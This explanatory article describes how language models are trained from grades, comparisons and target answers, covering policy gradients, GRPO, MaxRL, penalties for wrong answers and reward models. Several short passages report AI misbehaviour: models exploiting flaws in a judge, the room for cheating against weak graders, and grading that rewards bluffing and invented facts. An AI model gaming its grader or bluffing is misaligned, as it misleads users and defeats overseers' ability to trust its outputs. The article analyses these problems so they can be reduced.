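# Training language models from graded feedback: how a judge can teach what it cannot solve

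## Exact answers, grades and comparisons

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on the tasks they want it to do, in two basic ways. They can show the model a good answer and adjust the model to make that answer more likely. Or they can let the model write its own answers, have a person or a program grade them, and adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely.

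Grading takes a different skill from writing. A reader can notice that a summary misses the main point without being good at writing summaries, and a computer can run the tests for a program that none of the graders could have written. A model that learns from grades can therefore, at least in principle, become better at a task than its teachers. How much better depends on the task and on who does the grading. The hardest case is a question nobody knows the answer to.

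### What it means to copy an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how repeating this step produces a complete answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$:

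$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in turn, it will write exactly that answer one time in fifty. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and researchers call the model, viewed this way, a *policy*. All the training described here changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and this moves probability from some answers to others.

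A *target answer* is an answer that developers give the model to reproduce, and the person or model that wrote it is the *demonstrator*. Training on target answers is called *supervised fine-tuning*. At each position in the target answer, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the next token. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, works in nearly the same way on ordinary text. The formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show that the main difference is that fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the tokens of the answer, with the prompt taken as given.

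This procedure is simple and reliable, but it takes no account of how good an answer is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, pointed out that the procedure does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong synonym. It also pulls the model towards every target answer in the collection, including the bad ones.

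### Feedback that instructs and feedback that evaluates

The distinction between copying and being graded long predates language models. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, call the two kinds of feedback instructive and evaluative. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the learner's action and rates it without showing whether a better one existed. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, adds that evaluative feedback doesn't show the learner which way to change a poor attempt.

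Each kind of feedback suits a different kind of task. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004), describe tasks that people do easily but cannot explain, such as reading handwriting. A machine can learn these from examples that people have labeled with the right answer. They contrast these with tasks that people cannot do, or that a few people can do with great difficulty, such as playing master-level chess or running a national power grid efficiently and without failures. People can still score attempts at these tasks, but there may be no good examples to copy, so the learner has to work from the scores.

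Barto and Dietterich illustrate learning from scores with a person looking for mobile-phone reception. The person walks about, watching the signal indicator, and stops at the best spot they can find. Each reading measures the signal only where they are standing, not where the best spot is or even which way to step next, so they have to search. The next time they need to call from the same area, they go straight back to the spot that worked, and over the years they learn many such spots. Barto and Dietterich see the core of *reinforcement learning* as search combined with a long-term memory that shortens later searches. A language model searches by writing many different answers to a prompt, and its memory is its parameters, which training adjusts to make high-scoring answers more likely.

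Having to search is a disadvantage, because nobody can tell which of several options is best without also trying the worse ones. A person looking up a name in a telephone directory, by contrast, knows when they have found it. Sutton and Barto show the difficulty in a simulation with 2,000 random problems, each a choice among ten slot-machine levers with different average payouts. A learner that always pulled the lever with the best record so far found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the best lever had paid badly on its first pulls and the learner never went back to it. Learners that occasionally picked a lever at random did better in the long run.

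Barto and Dietterich argue that grades cannot, in general, be converted into target answers. A list of attempts with their scores does not contain the best answer unless the learner happened to try it. Converting target answers into grades is easy, since an attempt can always be scored by its closeness to a known right answer, but this makes the problem harder for no gain.

They also describe a weakness of copying that a better teacher would not fix. Suppose a machine learns to steer by imitating a good driver. The good driver never has two wheels off the road, so the machine never sees what to do there, and its first small mistake may lead to a crash. A machine that drives for itself and gets a bad score for leaving the road learns from its own mistakes to stay away from the edge. Language models have a version of this problem. During supervised fine-tuning, the model always continues the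 demonstrator's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

### One post, four kinds of feedback

A post from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data illustrates the differences. A 20-year-old man is going on his first date the next day, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. He and a woman he met at a festival will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

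The *target answer* here is the poster's own summary, which begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." It gives the learner a target for every token, which is far more detail than any grade contains, but the demonstrator has to write the whole summary well. This one is middling. A reader would probably think the man is dating again after a long relationship, which is not what he wrote, and fine-tuning will make the summary's exact wording more likely. The example is not unusual. When people rated summaries for the researchers on a seven-point scale, the posters' own summaries got full marks for overall quality only 23% of the time.

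The simplest grade is *pass or fail*. The judge might pass any summary that stays within the length limit and states nothing that the post does not. The learner receives one bit of information, so two summaries that pass get the same grade even if one reads much better. The judge also needs a clear criterion. A program can check length by counting tokens, but it takes a reader to decide whether "terrified" fairly describes a man who calls himself nervous, excited and a bit scared, and two careful readers could disagree.

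A *score out of ten* separates an excellent summary from an adequate one, but it still doesn't identify which sentence lowered the score. It also requires the judge to be consistent, so that a seven today means the same as a seven next week. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, likewise points out that raters need an absolute scale in mind to rate a picture from one to five, but not to compare two pictures.

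In a *comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. One model in the Reddit project summarised the post as "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", followed by the questions about the beach. Another wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and included the poster's nerves and request for tips. A judge could reasonably prefer the second summary because it says the date is the poster's first ever, which is the point of the post. The learner receives only the order of the two summaries, which could both be good or both be bad.

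The evidence that comparisons are quick and easy is mixed. In a small test with image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were not significantly faster than direct ratings, but that raters agreed more. With the paintings, a typical rater took 21 to 28 seconds for a single comparison and 12 to 46 for a single rating, yet comparisons took 108 of the 115 hours of expert work because a set of pictures yields so many pairs. Length and difficulty affect the time more than the format does. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed a little under a minute to put one item into a category of helpfulness or harmlessness. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question.

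People also often disagree when they compare answers carefully. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, had them write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, and ran a shared chat room for hard cases. Two labellers still agreed on the better summary only 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but cost three times as much. A model trained on such comparisons therefore gets a signal that is right on average but often wrong about individual pairs.

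### Who or what does the judging

*Judge* will mean whatever produces the grade or the comparison, and there are four kinds in common use:

- A person reads the answers and gives a verdict, as the Reddit labellers did.
- A reward model is a second model that has learned from many such verdicts to predict what a person would say.
- A prompted language model receives the answer together with written instructions for grading it, often a list of separate criteria called a rubric.
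- A program applies a fixed test, for instance by running code or by comparing a final number with the answer key.

Researchers tend to name training methods after the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the judge is usually a reward model; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the answer can be checked against a known solution or with a test; and reinforcement learning with rubrics as rewards.

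Somebody has to solve a maths problem to write its answer key. Developers could show that solution to the model as a target answer. If they show it only to the judge, it is a *reference answer*, and the model has to find its own way to the solution. The feedback is then evaluative, even though somebody had to solve the problem first. By contrast, a person can write a test suite for a program without having written the program.

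### How a present-day model goes through training

The recipe that became standard in 2022 had three steps. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI first fine-tuned InstructGPT, the model that made the recipe well known, on roughly 10,000 target answers. It then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally used reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have since grown much longer, and programs now do a large share of the judging.

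*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent training process from Amazon in unusual detail. The process has eight stages and starts from a public model that had only been pretrained. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples from public datasets, in which many of the demonstrators were language models. The second is reinforcement learning on maths, science and logic puzzles, where programs grade each answer one or zero. The third is competitive programming, where an answer gets a one only if it passes every test, with up to fifty tests per problem. The fourth trains the model to follow complicated instructions. Small programs check whatever a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs, and a prompted language model checks the rest, such as whether a reply avoids shellfish after the user mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. The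 next three stages are practice with tools such as web search. In the last stage, a learned reward model grades open-ended answers for which no firm test exists.

Fine-tuning comes first partly because a model can't learn from grades on a problem if all its attempts fail or all of them pass. The Amazon team therefore removed problems that the model already solved more than about 80% of the time and, in most stages, those it never solved. The later stages run roughly from the judge that is hardest to fool to the easiest, so that the model spends less time training against grades it could learn to exploit. Instruction-following is an exception that comes early despite its language-model judge, because the model was already close to doing it well and the team saw little room for cheating. The model had much of its ability before any grading began. After fine-tuning alone, it beat the original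 developer's finished version on four of the five benchmarks the team compared, and trailed only on a test of graduate-level science.

Other developers combine these methods differently. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training five specialist copies of the team's largest model by reinforcement learning, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and merging them into one. The team then returned to target answers for a last round of training, to repair gaps in the merged model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes specialists, each fine-tuned and then trained on grades, but combines them by on-policy distillation, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) already counts as part of the standard sequence. In on-policy distillation the model writes its own answer, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback is instructive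 because a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token along the way. This requires a teacher that is already good at the task.

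## How a grade changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model through nearly the same arithmetic. Each step makes a particular answer slightly more or less likely. The two methods differ in who writes that answer and in the size and direction of the change.

### Two updates side by side

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to nudge all the parameters at once so that a quantity rises fastest. In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstrator supplies a target answer $y^*$, and the training program takes a small step along

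$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer $y$ of its own, a judge gives it a grade $r$, and the program takes a small step along

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This second expression is the *policy gradient*. The number $b$ is the *baseline*, roughly the grade of a typical answer to this prompt, and the difference $r-b$ is the *advantage*. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies two differences between the two formulas. In the policy gradient, the answer comes from the model instead of from outside, and the multiplier, which is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, can be negative.

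The logarithm is there partly for convenience. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the program can work out the push token by token. It also follows from the goal of raising the average grade, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. The gradient of that average is $\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, it equals

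$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over answers that the model would write, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few of them. The formula uses only the grade, not how the judge arrived at it, so it is the same whether the judge is a person, a test suite or a second model.

Subtracting a baseline from the grades makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the updates from a constant grade cancel out over many samples. Without a baseline, a judge that grades every answer between 0.4 and 0.9 would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including the poor ones, and the probability of the better answers would grow only slowly relative to the rest.

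### Four answers to one problem

A common baseline is the mean grade of several answers the model gives to the same prompt. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a training step of this kind as sampling a group of answers, estimating each answer's advantage, and updating the model.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and a program passes only the first. The grades are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its grade minus the mean, so the right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all four answers fail, every grade equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all four pass, which is why the Amazon team behind Rufus-Air removed problems that were too easy or too hard.

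Suppose the task is an essay and a judge grades the four attempts 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The model moves towards the best essay even though it didn't get full marks. The judge only has to tell a better flawed essay from a worse one, so the model can learn without producing a perfect essay or seeing an example of one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides by the spread of the grades. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the formula for the advantage of answer $i$:

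$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. In the maths example the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale, but it also magnifies small differences in grades. Grades of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the 0.01 difference is noise in the judge's grading, it still gets the same weight in training as a full-point difference.

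GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction the update is moving it, the token stops contributing to the update.

### The penalty for drifting

Many developers add a second term that holds the model near its starting point. In the version that Hou and colleagues write down, training maximises

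$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. If the reference model gave an answer a probability of 5% and the model in training now gives it 20%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, that answer needs a grade about 0.14 higher to offset the penalty. The average of this log ratio over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

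According to Shenfeld and colleagues, practitioners adopted the penalty to keep training stable and stop models from exploiting flaws in the judge, and later noticed that it also reduced the loss of old skills.

### How little one grade contains

A single grade covers an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and in the basic method every token gets the same advantage. If one of the three failed maths answers gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong, training lowers the probability of all ten. Working out which parts of an answer earned its grade is the problem of *credit assignment*. Sampling several answers partly solves it. If all four answers open with the same sentence, that sentence gets an advantage of +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which add up to zero. Training therefore changes only the parts where the answers differ, and over many groups the steps that appear mostly in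 failures lose probability. Finding one bad step this way takes many samples.

Bad steps tend to occur where the model is least certain of its next token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports on failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks in which annotators marked the passage that caused the failure. Of these passages, 72% lay in the fifth of the attempt where the model was least certain, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. Using this pattern in training helped little. In a maths run, lightly filtering the tokens of failed answers by uncertainty raised the best average score on five benchmarks from 37.09% to 37.91%, but the filtered run was no longer ahead by the last measurement.

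Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass or fail can teach. If a fraction $p$ of the model's attempts pass, each verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when half the attempts pass. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) works out that the figure falls to about 0.81 bits when two attempts in eight pass and 0.54 when one in eight does. When 2% pass, it is about 0.14 bits. About four fifths of that comes from the rare successes. A pass at that rate is worth 5.6 bits because it is so unexpected, while each of the forty-nine failures that surround it is worth 0.03.

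By the same measure, a target answer that the model would have written one time in fifty carries 5.6 bits every time the model trains on it, and a long target can carry hundreds. Much of this information is about wording rather than correctness. Still, if somebody can write a good target, the model usually learns more from it than from one grade.

### What pass/fail training leaves out

Hard problems suffer from a further handicap, which Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trace to the goal of the training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a given problem, counting every way of writing a correct solution. Pass/fail reinforcement learning tries to raise $p$. Likelihood training, the principle behind pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, would try to raise $\log p$. The gradients of the two differ by a simple factor:

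$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Likelihood training would therefore give a problem with a 2% pass rate fifty times the weight that ordinary reinforcement learning gives it, and a problem with a 50% pass rate only twice the weight. The logarithm can be written as an endless sum:

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots$$

Each power $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that $n$ attempts all fail. The gradient of the first term is $\nabla_\theta\, p$, the ordinary policy gradient for pass/fail grades. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is, in this sense, a first-order approximation to likelihood training. The approximation is good when the model nearly always succeeds, but it omits the later terms, which are large when the model nearly always fails.

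Their method, MaxRL, restores the missing terms with a very small change. They prove that the likelihood gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's *successful* answers. An ordinary program adds up the successes and divides by the number of attempts, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of successes. In the form they use in practice, the advantage is the grade minus the group mean, divided by that mean. For a group of four answers, the three methods give these advantages:

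| Right answers in the group | Grade minus mean: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong | MaxRL: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3.00 / −1.00 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1.00 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxRL recovers only part of the sum when the number of attempts is limited. With sixteen attempts per problem, one with a 2% pass rate gets about 14 times its ordinary weight instead of 50 times. A problem with no successful attempts still has no effect on the model.

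Tajwar and colleagues first tested the idea on image classification, where exact likelihood training is possible and provides a comparison. They graded the classifier 1 for naming the right category and 0 otherwise. The ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress from its low starting point, even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL with enough guesses came close to exact likelihood training. On computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a standard method with 128. They also trained language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. When a perfect verifier could pick out correct solutions, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO.

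These models are small by commercial standards, and MaxRL applies only to pass/fail grades. Its heavier weighting also amplifies a judge's mistakes. If the only pass in a group of four is an error, MaxRL pushes the model towards a wrong answer four times as hard as the plain method does.

The same algebra also covers supervised fine-tuning on a target $y^*$. If the judge passes only an exact copy of $y^*$, then $p$ equals $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, and the likelihood gradient is the supervised fine-tuning update. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward.

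### Three arguments for grades

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg was puzzled that developers use a signal as weak and expensive as a grade when copying good answers works well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) discusses three possible reasons, the last of which comes from a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI.

The most intuitive reason to train on grades instead of demonstrations is that there are many good ways to say the same thing, and supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for all of them except the demonstrator's. It may push the model towards a phrasing that is hard for it to produce when it already has an equally good one. Goldberg never found this argument very convincing, since supervised fine-tuning works well in practice.

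Goldberg takes negative feedback more seriously. A demonstrator shows only correct answers, and a careless one can leave out examples that matter. If a learner sees many additions but none that involve carrying a digit, it could fit every example without ever carrying. If it can try 27 + 15 and be told that 32 is wrong, it can discover the mistake. He notes that in learning theory, a learner that can test its own guesses is much more powerful than one that can only watch, provided the teacher answers truthfully.

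Schulman's argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory, such as somebody's date of birth. If the model has already stored the date given in the target answer, training teaches it to use stored facts. If it has not, training still makes it more likely to answer such questions with a date. The model may just memorise this one date, which does little harm or good. But training is meant to teach habits that carry over to new questions, and the habit here is to state a date that the model has not stored. The demonstrator cannot avoid teaching this habit, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has stored. When a judge grades the model's own answers, invented dates mostly get bad grades, so in the long run the model should do better by relying on stored facts or saying that it does not know.

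Goldberg concludes that when developers train a model on answers from another company's chatbot, the model learns to make up facts, because the chatbot's answers draw on knowledge the model doesn't have. The model may also learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know.

In the comments under Goldberg's post, one reader pointed to a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored. In the figure, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning invents facts less often than the models that also had reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Another reader replied that the figure pools models of several sizes, that only the largest model shows the difference, and that reinforcement learning had larger benefits on other measures, such as following the instruction. A third reader doubted the mechanism, because fine-tuning usually changes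 all of a model's parameters and so might store the new fact properly, as pretraining does.

The InstructGPT result shows that training on grades does not automatically stop a model from inventing facts. It does not refute Schulman's argument about targets, which depends on a judge that marks invented facts down. InstructGPT's judge was a reward model trained on people's comparisons, and a person who does not look up a plausible date may well prefer the answer that includes it.

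### When grades reward guessing

Even a judge that catches every false statement can teach a model to bluff. Suppose the model answers a birthday question four times. One date is right, two are wrong, and the fourth answer is "I don't know". If the judge gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other three answers get −0.25 each. Training then discourages the honest answer as much as the false ones.

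The remedy is to make errors cost more than silence. Let a right answer score +1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. A model that is right with probability $c$ expects to score $c - k(1-c)$ if it answers, which is better than 0 only when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 3, the four birthday answers score 1, −3, −3 and 0, and their advantages become +2.25, −1.75, −1.75 and +1.25. Training now makes "I don't know" more likely. It reinforces the lucky guess even more, but such guesses are rarely right, so over many questions guessing scores worse than saying "I don't know".

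Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why models still make things up despite much work on the problem. They prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score that reply below a partly invented answer. These benchmarks test finished models and don't supply training grades, but they affect training indirectly because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models.

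In the follow-up *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the question itself states the scoring rule. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, where the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

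A penalty works only as well as the model's sense of its own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, abstained only below about 39% confidence, as if an error lost it roughly 0.6 points. When given a threshold, it adjusted, but its confidence affected its decisions only about two thirds as much as it should have. Those experiments changed the model's instructions, not its training. Goldberg points out that grades can train a model to abstain only if it already says "I don't know" sometimes, because otherwise the judge has nothing to reward. He suggests teaching the phrase with a few target answers first, and warns that either method may leave the model abstaining too often.

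### Copying and grading compared

Researchers can test which method teaches more by training the same model both ways. In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with "left" and "right".

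Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computing. On text versions of the tasks, reinforcement learning raised success under the changed card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%, apparently because the model had learned to produce compass directions regardless of the instructions. With images, reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

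Some of the advantage in this comparison comes from practice at correcting mistakes, because in the reinforcement learning runs the verifier replied to each attempt and the model could revise its answer. Under the new card rule, the gain was 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten. Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, the model rambled so much that the verifier found no answer to grade, and every run failed. Starting from a model that had been fine-tuned for too long did not work either. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later studies disagree about how much fine-tuning should come first. Some find that it helps weak models and harms strong ones, and some reported improvements over the usual order turned out to come from software bugs.

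Shenfeld and colleagues studied what a model loses when it learns something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, either by grading its answers or by having it copy example answers. They used the same prompts for both methods and tried dozens of settings, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal skill on the new task, the graded models kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the copying models lost a good deal, most of all in maths. The grades were pass or fail, and there was no penalty for drifting from the original model.

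Their explanation is that a model learning from its own answers stays close to where it began. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, whichever training method was used. In one experiment, a small network that could recognise digits and items of clothing had to learn to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. Supervised fine-tuning forced arbitrary choices among the correct labels, which moved the network far from its starting point and damaged its knowledge of clothing. Reinforcement learning let the network keep the labels it already favoured. This gives the diversity argument more weight than Goldberg allowed it.

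The experiment also shows that grades were not essential to limiting forgetting. When the researchers worked out which correct labels would disturb the network least and used those as targets, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a further test on the science questions, they removed the negative feedback, so the language model trained only on its own correct answers, and it kept its old skills about as well as before. Adding wrong answers from another model to ordinary copying did not reduce forgetting. For forgetting, at least, it mattered that the model wrote the answers itself, and negative feedback mattered little. The researchers did not test the largest models.

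Two studies from 2026 challenge the claim that copying only memorises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 long maths solutions that a larger model had written, keeping only those with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of better maths and little or no gain elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on a coding benchmark had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its score on graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%. Scores on several other subjects fell before they rose, so a short experiment would have measured them at their lowest. Training on poor solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%. Weaker models gained little, and the long solutions also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The study shows that copying can generalise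 under good conditions, but not that it generalises as well as grading.

Hou and colleagues tested that stronger claim in November 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and measured its average score on twelve tasks outside maths. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did as well in maths but worse on the other tasks. They argue that this common comparison is unfair because reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem. Most of the gap closed when they fine-tuned the model on as many correct solutions as had come up during reinforcement learning, about 39,000. Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning when they also added 98,000 incorrect solutions, which made the total number of answers equal.

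Wrong answers help as targets, Hou and colleagues suggest, because many contain good steps before the mistake, which a failing grade would make less likely. They also found that larger collections included more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and that these carried over to other subjects. An earlier study, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), likewise found that plain supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data suit the task.

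The results from 2025 and 2026 conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shenfeld's group and Hou's both found that good targets resemble what the model might have written itself. In the Hou group's experiments, solutions from a model similar to the learner worked better than solutions from a stronger but less similar one, and the best mixture of solutions outperformed reinforcement learning. But nine tenths of that mixture came from a copy of the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the graded training had to come first.

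## How comparisons become a learned judge

A program can grade maths answers as fast as a model writes them. Nobody has such a program for summaries or advice, and people cannot read every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them. The reward model gives noisy scores, but as *DDO-RM* (2026) points out, developers can reuse it on any number of answers.

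The human judgements are usually comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) says this is because absolute scores are hard to collect. Reinforcement learning still needs a score for each answer, so developers have to turn the comparisons into scores.

### From choices to scores

They mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

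$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88% and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Under this formula, people sometimes disagree, most often about answers of similar quality. Two labellers of the Reddit summaries agreed on 72% of pairs. If every pair were equally hard, that would mean each labeller picked the better summary about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6.

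A reward model usually starts out as a copy of the language model that developers want to train. They remove the final layer, which produces the probabilities of the next token, and put in a layer that produces a single number. The reward model reads the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a score. For each comparison between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training reduces the loss

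$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.27 when the preferred answer is 1 point ahead and 0.73 when it is 1 point behind, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

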